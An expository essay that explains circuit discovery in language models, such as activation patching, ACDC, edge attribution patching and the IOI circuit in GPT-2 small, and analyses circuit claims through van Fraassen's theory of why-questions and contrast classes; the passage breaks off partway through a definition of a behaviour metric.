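# Why-questions, contrast classes and relevance relations in the explanation of neural networks

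## Language model circuits and how they are found

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers credit with producing a particular behaviour. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers use circuits to explain, for example, why a network completes a sentence correctly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question is not definite until the asker has settled which alternatives to consider and what kind of reason would count as an answer. Researchers settle much of this before they look for a circuit, when they choose example sentences, a score and a comparison case.

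### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model first computes a score for each token, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose logit is higher than another's by *d* is *e*ᵈ times as probable.

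Nearly all current language models are transformers. Much circuit research builds on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream, and the model finally converts the total at the last position into logits. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one component added to it.

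The components that write to the stream are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, and writes the result at the query's position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a token when it puts most of its weight there. An MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

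### From a behaviour to a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should prefer "Mary" (the indirect object) to "John" (the subject). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, picked this task partly because a simple rule solves it: predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the workflow that this and several similar studies had followed.

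The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour, a dataset and a metric. The dataset is a set of prompts chosen to represent the behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names, plus places and objects from a short list of common words. The metric reduces the model's output to one number. They used the logit difference, which here is the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong one, "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its probability averaged only 49%, though, and the logit difference does not measure how the model distributes probability among words other than the two names. Other behaviours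 need other metrics. In the Greater-Than task, the prompt is a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the metric is the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of endings of 17 or below.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a unit of a circuit. They can use whole attention heads and MLP layers, use single neurons, or count the same head separately at each token position.

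Next they write counterfactual prompts, altered versions of the originals used for comparison (many papers call them corrupted prompts). "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to" has the same grammar as the original but repeats no name, so it has no single right answer. The choice of counterfactual matters a lot because the experiments that follow can detect only components that process the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

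Those experiments are mostly activation patching. Researchers run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its activations, the numbers that each component outputs. They then run it on the original prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation carry on. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey, give the quantity of interest as an indirect effect:

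IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here *m* is the metric, *x* the prompt, *z* the component, z₁ its normal activation and z₂ the replacement. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets the component's value. A large drop in the logit difference means the model relied on that component.

Patching can be done in either direction. Putting counterfactual activations into the original run ("noising") shows what breaks the behaviour, while putting original activations into the counterfactual run ("denoising") shows what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two methods can identify different components. Suppose component C needs signals from both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the output, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't restore the output, so denoising one component at a time misses both. If C needs only one of the two signals,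 denoising one component at a time finds both and noising one at a time misses them.

Ablation is a cruder method than patching, in which researchers remove a component's contribution entirely. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average over a collection of prompts, which removes information that varies across the prompts but keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template to preserve grammatical information.

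The next step is pruning, which Conmy and colleagues automated with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it patches the incoming connections, or edges, one at a time and checks how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently, so a higher τ leaves a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere. Its results varied with the metric and the counterfactual prompts, and it tended to miss attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

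Last, researchers test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring what fraction of the full model's score remains. This fraction is called faithfulness.

### Estimating the effect of a patch with gradients

Patching is expensive because every measurement needs its own run of the model. Testing 32,000 edges on a hundred prompts would take 3.2 million runs, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the measurement with an estimate. Call the metric *L*, and call the activation on an edge e_clean in the original run and e_corr in the counterfactual run. The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the rate at which the metric responds to a very small change in that activation. If the rate held steady all the way from e_clean to e_corr, patching the edge would change the metric by

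ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at e_clean.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages the absolute value of this estimate over pairs of prompts, ranks the edges and keeps the top *k*.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the effects of patching only roughly. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). The method fails completely if the metric is KL divergence from the intact model. That divergence is at its minimum of zero before any edge is patched, so the gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of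 three tasks. Syed and colleagues called this surprising, and they conceded that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison.

Saturation is a milder version of the flat-gradient problem. The metric can level off near the original prompt, so that an edge that matters gets a score close to zero. The usual remedy is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient along a straight line from the counterfactual input to the original one (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). Researchers now apply it to larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG or a second attribution method to extract circuits from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, and IOI is still one of its six tasks.

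### The IOI circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues did their search largely by hand. They proposed that GPT-2 small carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads behind each step by starting at the output and working back. Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of a component, so they devised path patching, which changes only what one head passes to one chosen target and holds the other heads at their original values. With the logits as the target, three heads stood out because replacing their output with their output from a three-name sentence greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name mover heads.

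Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct their attention to "Mary". Patching those four heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". Tracing the circuit back another step revealed heads that act at the second "John" and attend either to the first "John" or to the word just after it. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

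| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Register the same repetition, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
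| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues examined the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") most closely. The three-step algorithm does not specify whether these heads pass on the word "John" or the position where "John" first occurred. The researchers built sentences that inverted one of these signals and kept the other intact, then patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × word, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. GPT-2 small therefore arrives at "Mary" mostly by avoiding a position in the sentence, and only secondarily by avoiding the name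 "John".

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They kept eight of these backup heads, using an effect-size cut-off of 2% that they describe as arbitrary.

Since each head is included only at particular token positions, the circuit covers 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. With the rest mean-ablated, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. That is a strong result for such a small part of the network, but the circuit failed its discoverers' hardest test. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should reduce the logit difference by about the same amount in both. A search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly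 as much as the full model's original logit difference.

### What the finished claim leaves out

Researchers still use the 2022 circuit as a benchmark. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, takes the published head groups as its reference circuit. But the result is mostly reported in brief. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), says that researchers described "the full circuit, consisting of 26 attention heads". "Full" is an overstatement, given the test above, and the phrase omits the templates, the metric, the three-name sentences and the 2% cut-off.

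A different choice at any of these points might well have changed the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates can trigger different circuits for the same task. The circuit contains no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues chose to study attention heads and left the MLPs running throughout. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means that "John" now had the higher logit. The count of 26 heads also depends on the standard for inclusion. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched the same model, on the same task, for the smallest set of heads sufficient by its own test at a threshold of 0.9, and found three, all S-inhibition heads.

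The method of ablation may be the most awkward case, because it is hard to say which choice is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that zero and mean ablation define different tasks. Zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model predict a name at all, so a circuit that passes has to include that machinery. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name leaves that machinery in place, so the circuit only has to select the right name given that some name is due. Researchers could publish either result as "the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small", and readers couldn't tell from that description alone which of the two results it refers to.

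## Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

A sentence beginning with "why" can express two different questions, just as the phrase "the IOI circuit" can describe two different results. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, built a theory of explanation on that ambiguity. The book defends the view that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, which are theories that fit everything observable. Explanation seemed to threaten this view, because if scientists also want explanations, and only a true theory can explain, then they need the truth about unobservable things as well. Van Fraassen replied that false theories often explain. Newton's theory, for example, explained the tides even though it is not correct. On his account, an explanation contains the same sort of information as a description, but it counts as an explanation because it answers a why-question.

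### Two problems for earlier accounts

Van Fraassen most needed to replace Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes in detail. On this model, an explanation is an argument whose premises are true and include at least one law of nature, and whose conclusion describes the event. If the laws are only statistical, the premises must make the event highly probable. Either way, someone who knew the premises would have had good reason to expect the event.

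Good grounds for expecting something don't always explain it. Suppose a flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. Anyone who knows the sun's elevation can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 100 feet high. Philosophers call this the asymmetry of explanation. Similarly, a falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm but doesn't explain it.

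There are also explanations that give no grounds for expecting the event. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and doctors explain a case of paresis by pointing to the syphilis. But few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so nobody could reasonably have expected it in a particular patient.

Wesley Salmon proposed the weaker condition that a fact A helps to explain an event E if A changes the probability of E, so that P(E | A) ≠ P(E). Untreated syphilis meets this condition as an explanation of paresis, since paresis is more common among people with untreated syphilis than in the general population. But the condition is symmetrical. If A changes the probability of E, then E changes the probability of A, so the flagpole and the barometer remain counterexamples. In another counterexample, from Nancy Cartwright, someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills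 90% of the plants. The spraying changes the probability that a given plant is alive, but no one would say that a surviving plant is alive because someone sprayed it.

Van Fraassen thought that a theory of explanation also had to account for what he called rejections, cases where scientists turn down a request for an explanation even though the event falls squarely within their theory. Atomic physics covers the decay of uranium, but physicists don't try to explain why an atom decayed at one moment and not a little later. When Aristotelians asked why a body keeps its velocity if nothing acts on it, Galileo's followers rejected the question. Which requests scientists reject can change over time. Chemists before Lavoisier explained the qualities of compounds, nineteenth-century chemists thought that these needed no explanation, and later chemists took up the question again. In the case of paresis,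 doctors seem both to have an explanation and to lack one. They can explain why John has the disease and his brothers don't, since only John had syphilis, but not why John has it and other people with syphilis don't.

### What the word "why" leaves open

Sylvain Bromberger had already approached explanation through why-questions. He treated "why" as a word that turns a statement P into a question, and he called P the question's presupposition because the question does not arise if P is false. Van Fraassen agreed but, following Bengt Hansson, argued that P alone does not determine what someone is asking. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why it was the apple that he ate, or why he ate it instead of doing something else with it. "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer if the asker wonders why Adam didn't hand the apple back to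 Eve untouched, but not if the asker wonders why he didn't choose a different fruit.

These questions differ in their alternatives, and van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class. People rarely list them, because in most conversations everyone knows what they are. In a note to the reprinted chapter *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) suggested that Bromberger had ignored this unspoken "rather than" and then had to make up for it in his account of answers.

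The contrast class solves the puzzle about paresis. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, rather than one of her other sons, has the disease. The doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose someone asks about the same man just after learning that everyone in his country club has had untreated syphilis. The alternatives are now that another member of the club has paresis instead, and the doctor's answer no longer favours him over any of them.

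However, the contrast class does not account for the asymmetry of explanation. Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, the topic is more probable than the members of the contrast class on average. The flagpole's shadow and the sun's elevation make a height of 100 feet far more probable than any other height, so by this standard the shadow would still explain the pole's height.

Van Fraassen concluded that why-questions must also differ in the kind of reason they ask for. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. To explain a death on the road, a physician might cite multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake block, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. These answers can't be combined into one complete answer, because that would require keeping some factors fixed while also varying them.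 The planner takes the brakes as given and says the accident need not have happened if the driver had had a clear view, whereas the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and says the same of better brakes.

If asymmetry comes from the kind of reason people want, then a change in what they want should sometimes reverse it. Van Fraassen accepted this as a crucial test of his account and wrote a short story to meet it. A guest at a French country house complains about the long shadow that a tower casts on the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, explains the shadow by the height of the tower. He built it in 1930 to commemorate Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. Later that night, a housemaid tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would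 cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be high enough for that. The housemaid thus explains the tower's height by its shadow, which reverses the Chevalier's explanation.

The story is weaker than van Fraassen needed it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to several critics the obvious reply that the Chevalier's desire for a long shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. Van Fraassen comes close to granting this when he introduces the story as a change from one sort of cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". So the story shows only that whether a reply is relevant depends on the kind of reason the asker wants, not that an effect can explain its own cause. Van Fraassen had a plainer example of how relevance depends on the asker, in which a father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally the father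 wants an answer like "because we are expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and he is afraid of a short circuit, he wants to hear that the switch is closed and the current is reaching the bulb through it.

### The question as a triple

To make this precise, van Fraassen drew on the logic of questions developed by Nuel Belnap, whose book with Thomas B. Steel appeared in 1976. Belnap's basic notion is the direct answer, which gives just enough information to answer the question completely. If someone asks whether you can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "You can get there both by ferry and by plane" is a direct answer, but "You can get there by ferry" gives too little information. C. L. Hamblin had proposed in 1958 that a question's set of direct answers uniquely identifies it. Van Fraassen tentatively adopted this as a simplifying assumption.

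A presupposition of a question is any proposition that all its direct answers imply. "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" presupposes that you wore at least one of them. Someone who wore neither can't truthfully give a direct answer and can only deny the presupposition. Belnap called such a denial a corrective answer.

A why-question has no definite set of direct answers until the context supplies its topic, contrast class and relevance relation. Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?", asked about a piece of equipment in a power station.

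- **The topic**, P_k, is the proposition that the question is about and takes to be true, here that this conductor is warped.
- **The contrast class**, X = {P₁, …, P_k, …}, is a set of propositions that includes the topic. The asker may want to know why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it has warped rather than kept its shape. Philosophers often call the members of X other than the topic foils.
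- **The relevance relation**, R, is the relation that a proposition must bear to the topic and contrast class to count as the kind of reason requested. The asker may want the events that led up to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch. An asker who already knows those events may want the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. Someone who takes the warping to be deliberate may want to know what purpose it serves.

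The question is the triple Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩. If two people use the same words but differ on any of the three, they are asking different questions.

R relates a reason to the topic and the contrast class together, because the kind of reason people want can depend on the contrast. Someone might ask what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than a pear, and the answer could be that Eve offered him an apple. The same person might then ask what motive led him to eat it rather than refuse it. Eve's offer is a circumstance, so it isn't the kind of reason they want this time.

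A direct answer to a why-question has the form:

P_k in contrast to the rest of X because A.

A proposition B is a direct answer to Q exactly if there is some proposition A such that A bears R to ⟨P_k, X⟩, and B is true exactly when P_k is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true. Van Fraassen called A the core of the answer.

The presuppositions follow from this definition. Every direct answer implies the topic, and every direct answer implies that the foils are false. The core varies from one direct answer to the next, but each implies that its own core is true, so all of them imply that at least one relevant proposition is true. A why-question therefore presupposes that:

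1. its topic is true;
2. no other member of its contrast class is true;
3. at least one proposition that bears R to the topic and contrast class is true.

For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A is the kind of reason requested. Many philosophers would expect it to assert more, either a causal connection or at least that P_k would have been false without A. Suppose someone asks him why he got up at seven. If they want the events that led to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If they want his motive, he would say that he had none and got up from force of habit. He might still mention the clatter, but without "because". Causes matter only if the asker's R requires them. This lenience led to the theory's best-known objection, Philip Kitcher and Salmon's argument that with no limits on R, any true proposition can explain any other.

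Relevance also depends on distinctions that are lost when a proposition is treated as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, as logicians often do. Each chemical element has its own atomic structure and its own spectrum, the pattern of light it gives off when excited. Given atomic physics, a sample has sodium's structure in exactly the worlds where it has sodium's spectrum. But the structure may be relevant to a question when the spectrum isn't, so the two propositions must be different even though they are true in the same worlds. Van Fraassen preferred to distinguish propositions more finely, for example by the facts that make them true.

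### When a question arises

People usually ask why because they don't know the answer, so they can't already know that all the presuppositions are true. Van Fraassen therefore separated whether a question's presuppositions are true from whether the question arises. He called the claim that the topic is true and all the foils are false the central presupposition. Let K be the theory and factual information that people accept in a given conversation. A question arises in that conversation exactly if K implies the central presupposition and does not imply that any presupposition is false.

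Anyone who asks the question must already accept that the topic is true and the foils are false. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis if both have it. The requirement on reasons is weaker, because K only has to leave open that some relevant proposition is true.

This definition explains why scientists reject some why-questions rather than leave them unanswered. Suppose a doctor asks what physical difference caused John to develop paresis when other men with syphilis did not. Doctors have found no such difference, but they haven't ruled one out, so the question arises and stays unanswered. Now suppose someone asks which earlier event made a uranium atom decay at this moment rather than later. If K includes atomic physics and the belief that the theory is complete, K implies that no such event occurred, and the question does not arise. Einstein thought the theory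 must be incomplete, so the question would arise relative to his K. Given what they accept, physicists are right to reject the question, but they may have to take it up again if their theory changes.

Whether a question arises depends on what people accept, so a question can arise even if one of its presuppositions is false. It can also fail to arise when all of them are true, if the people involved don't accept the topic. Even a question that arises and has only true presuppositions may have no good answer. If R is permissive, many true propositions may be of the requested kind without any of them favouring the topic over the foils.

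### How good an answer is

Van Fraassen presented the theory up to this point as basically correct and said that he had "rather less confidence" in the rest. He proposed evaluating an answer "because A" by how probable A is, how far A favours the topic over the foils, and how the answer compares with other answers to the same question. If K implies that A is false, the answer is ruled out immediately. Otherwise K gives A some probability, and a higher probability is better.

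It is harder to say how far A favours the topic. The asker already knows that the topic is true, so its probability given everything they know is 1, and no answer can raise it. The asker therefore has to set that knowledge aside and use only a part of K, which van Fraassen called K(Q). This part contains the general theory and some other facts, but nothing that implies the topic. Van Fraassen suggested in a note that K(Q) should be compatible with every member of the contrast class. He admitted that neither he nor his predecessors could say much more about how to select it, and he left the choice to context.

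If K(Q) and A together imply that the topic is true and the foils are false, the answer gets the highest marks. Otherwise, it scores well if it shifts probability towards the topic relative to the foils, which can happen even if the topic itself becomes less probable. Van Fraassen illustrated this with 1,000 possible outcomes and the question "Why E₁ rather than E₂, …, E₁₀₀₀?"

| Outcome | Probability before the answer | Probability given A |
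|---|---|---|
| E₁ (the topic) | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| E₂ to E₁₀, each | 0.099 | about 0.00091 |
| E₁₁ to E₁₀₀₀, each | about 0.00001 | about 0.00091 |
| All 1,000 together | 1 | 1 |

The small value in the last column is 910/999,000. The reprint's 10/999,000 must be a misprint, because with that value the probabilities given A would add up to only about 0.1.

Before the answer, E₁ was tied with nine other outcomes as the most probable. After it, E₁ is nearly 99 times as probable as any other single outcome, although its probability has fallen from 0.099 to 0.090. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes favouring as raising the topic's conditional probability, which is simpler than van Fraassen's view and inconsistent with this example.

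Van Fraassen declined to give a formula for favouring, but he named two things that matter: the topic's minimum odds, meaning its odds against its strongest rival, which should go up, and the number of foils that tie for strongest rival, which should go down. In his own example, the minimum odds rise from 1 to about 99, but the number of tied rivals also rises, from 9 to 999, because the answer makes all the foils equally probable. He must have thought that a large enough gain in the odds outweighs the increase in tied rivals, though he didn't say how to trade one against the other.

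Van Fraassen hoped that the example would make sense of cases in which, according to Salmon, an explanation lowers the probability of what it explains. The example can do this only where there are several foils or the contrast class leaves out some possibilities. If the topic and a single foil cover every possibility, any probability the topic loses goes to the foil, so the topic's odds fall. In Cartwright's poison ivy case, the plant is either alive or dead, so learning that someone sprayed it makes "alive" less probable and "dead" more probable. The spraying therefore does not favour the topic, that the plant is alive.

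An answer can also favour the topic in a way that the overall probabilities don't show. Van Fraassen used another of Cartwright's examples, with invented figures. The probability that Tom has heart disease is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 given that he smokes. But among people who exercise, the probability is 1/6 for smokers and 1/8 for the whole group. Among people who don't exercise, it is 1 for smokers and 3/4 for the whole group. Smoking makes heart disease more probable in each group, and the effect disappears overall only because smokers in this example exercise more than other people. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Van Fraassen therefore added a rule for cases that can be divided by a set of explanatorily relevant alternatives, exactly one of which must hold. If A favours the topic whichever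 alternative holds, then A favours the topic.

When people compare answers, they should ask which is more probable and which favours the topic more. They should also ask whether one answer makes another irrelevant. The test for this is screening off, an idea that Salmon took over from Hans Reichenbach. A proposition C screens off A from the topic B if A makes no difference to B's probability once C is given:

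P(B | C and A) = P(B | C)

Van Fraassen's example is a university that admits a smaller share of women applicants than of men. Janet applied and was rejected. "Because she is a woman" seems to favour her rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to the departments that admit fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected, so "Because she applied in history" is the better answer.

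Screening off does not always count against an answer, and whether it does depends partly on R. Suppose the question asks what physical process killed Peter, and the answer is a heavy blow on the head. We also know that Paul murdered Peter in some way. Given the murder, Peter's death is certain and the blow adds nothing to its probability, but the murder doesn't describe a physical process, so it isn't a competing answer to this question. An incomplete answer can also be good. A report of how hard the blow was would screen off the statement that there was a blow, but that statement would still be true and informative. Finally, in a deterministic process, each state of a system fixes the next one. Any earlier state can then explain a later one, and each of these answers is screened off by another that is just as good. Van Fraassen therefore claimed only that an answer is better in some respect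 than another if it screens off the other and is not screened off by it in return.

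## Which question a circuit claim answers

No published work seems to apply van Fraassen's whole theory to circuits. The closest precedent may be *Explanation from Specification* (2020), which addresses why a system produced a particular output for some input rather than the other possibilities in a set X. Circuit claims are about the parts of a network, and usually about many inputs, so turning one into a triple ⟨P_k, X, R⟩ requires a few more decisions. The account below extends van Fraassen's theory, and circuit researchers have not proposed it.

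### From study design to question

The behaviour and the task dataset supply the topic. Wang and colleagues say their result explains "how the model produces a high logit difference" between the two names. The topic is therefore that GPT-2 small, on sentences from their 15 templates, gives the indirect object's name a logit that is on average 3.56 higher than the subject's.

The topic has to include the dataset and the scoring rule, because "GPT-2 small can do IOI" describes several different facts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is roughly 80%, while Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the right name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time. These figures needn't conflict, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both. It would then score lower on a test that requires "Mary" to come first.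 Researchers can also make the topic true by selecting prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) filters its IOI dataset to keep only prompts that GPT-2 small gets right.

The metric and the counterfactual prompts determine the contrast class. With the logit difference, "John" is the only foil. If the metric were whether "Mary" is the most probable token, every other token in the vocabulary would be a foil. The choice of metric can change which components seem to matter. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, an open language model, left the indirect object as the top token on nearly every prompt but sharply reduced its lead over the subject. Researchers who recorded only the top token would have missed this effect.

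The components and the permitted interventions supply the relevance relation. Facts about GPT-2 small's training text help explain its preference for "Mary", but circuit researchers aren't looking for those facts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic (about things actually present in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Each study then narrows the relation further. Wang and colleagues considered only the effects of patching attention heads at particular token positions, so a fact about an MLP layer might be true and important but not the kind of reason they were looking for.

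Written out in full, the question behind the IOI circuit is something like this:

> On sentences from the 15 templates, why is GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object's name on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject's name, rather than equal or lower? The comparison is with sentences that have three unrelated names, and an answer may cite only what attention heads do at particular token positions.

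In van Fraassen's terms, the description of what the 26 heads do is the core of the answer.

### Contrasts between outputs and between prompts

The contrast class in that question combines two kinds of comparison. The first keeps the prompt fixed and varies the output. For example, why does the model favour "Mary" rather than "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"? The second varies the prompt. For example, why does the model favour "Mary" after that prompt but "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to"?

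The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber drew this distinction in 2002. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, lists their four types of question. These apply to language models if the "object" is the model's run on a particular prompt.

| Type | General form | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why does the model favour "Mary" here? |
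| P-contrast | Why does a have P, rather than Q? | Why "Mary" rather than "John" here? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why "Mary" here but "John" after the other prompt? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P at time t, but Q at time t′? | Why "Mary" now but "John" earlier in training? |

Van Fraassen put all such alternatives into one contrast class. We can ask why his conductor is warped rather than straight, or why this conductor rather than that one is warped. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that this treats two different things as one. If we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, Jones's case isn't an alternative to Smith's, because both men could have had the disease. We are asking why Smith has paresis rather than not having it, and why Jones doesn't have it rather than having it. We answer both questions with the same generalisation,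 that only people with untreated syphilis get paresis. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels and reserves "contrast class" for incompatible outcomes of a single case.

Comparing two prompts gives a contrast of parallels, since what the model does on one doesn't limit what it can do on the other. A good answer should therefore explain both runs with the same generalisation, such as that the name movers copy whichever name occurs only once. When the second prompt swaps the names, "Mary" and "John" are the possible outcomes in both runs, and the parallel is exact. The three-name sentences used by Wang and colleagues are a less exact parallel because they have no single right answer. The comparison there is between a strong preference for one of two names and the absence of any reason for that preference.

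Miller gives precise definitions of the two kinds of question, using structural causal models. Such a model, M, is a set of variables with equations that determine the value of each variable from the others, apart from a few whose values come from outside. A context u fixes those outside values. For a language model, the equations describe the network's computation and u is the prompt. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true when M runs on u. Miller's two questions are:

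- Alternative: why (M, u) ⊨ φ rather than ψ?
- Congruent: why (M, u) ⊨ φ but (M′, u′) ⊨ ψ?

P-contrasts are alternative questions, in which ψ is a foil that didn't happen. O-contrasts and T-contrasts are congruent questions, in which ψ did happen, either on another input or in another version of the model.

An answer to either question is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The values x of the variables X must be part of the cause of φ, the values y must be part of the cause of ψ, and each variable must have different values in x and y. Miller's example is a program that identifies arthropods from their features. It labels an image a bee rather than a fly because the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The animal's six legs are a cause of the label "bee", but they aren't part of the answer because flies also have six legs.

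The two questions differ in where y comes from. For a congruent question, y is the value that X actually had in the second case. An alternative question has no second case, so y has to come from a hypothetical situation in which ψ is true. In Miller's example this makes no difference, because an image can count as a fly in only one way. But a language model could favour "John" in many ways, and each might involve different activations, so the question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" doesn't determine what should replace an activation.

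Patching studies usually avoid this by combining the two questions. The metric compares two outputs on one prompt, as in an alternative question, while the replacement activation comes from a second prompt, as in a congruent question. Miller derives a result that closely matches the two directions of patching. If X contains all the contrastive causes for two runs of the same model (strictly, a largest consistent subset of them), then setting X to y in the first run makes ψ true, and setting X to x in the second run makes φ true. These are noising and denoising, respectively, in the ideal case where the patch completely changes the outcome. Patching a single component rarely does that, so researchers measure how far the metric moves.

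*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* defines a behaviour in a way that makes both comparisons explicit. Its example is subject-verb agreement, with "The book on the table" as the original prompt and "The books on the table" as the counterfactual. The behaviour is

[P(singular | book) − P(plural | book)] − [P(singular | books) − P(plural | books)],

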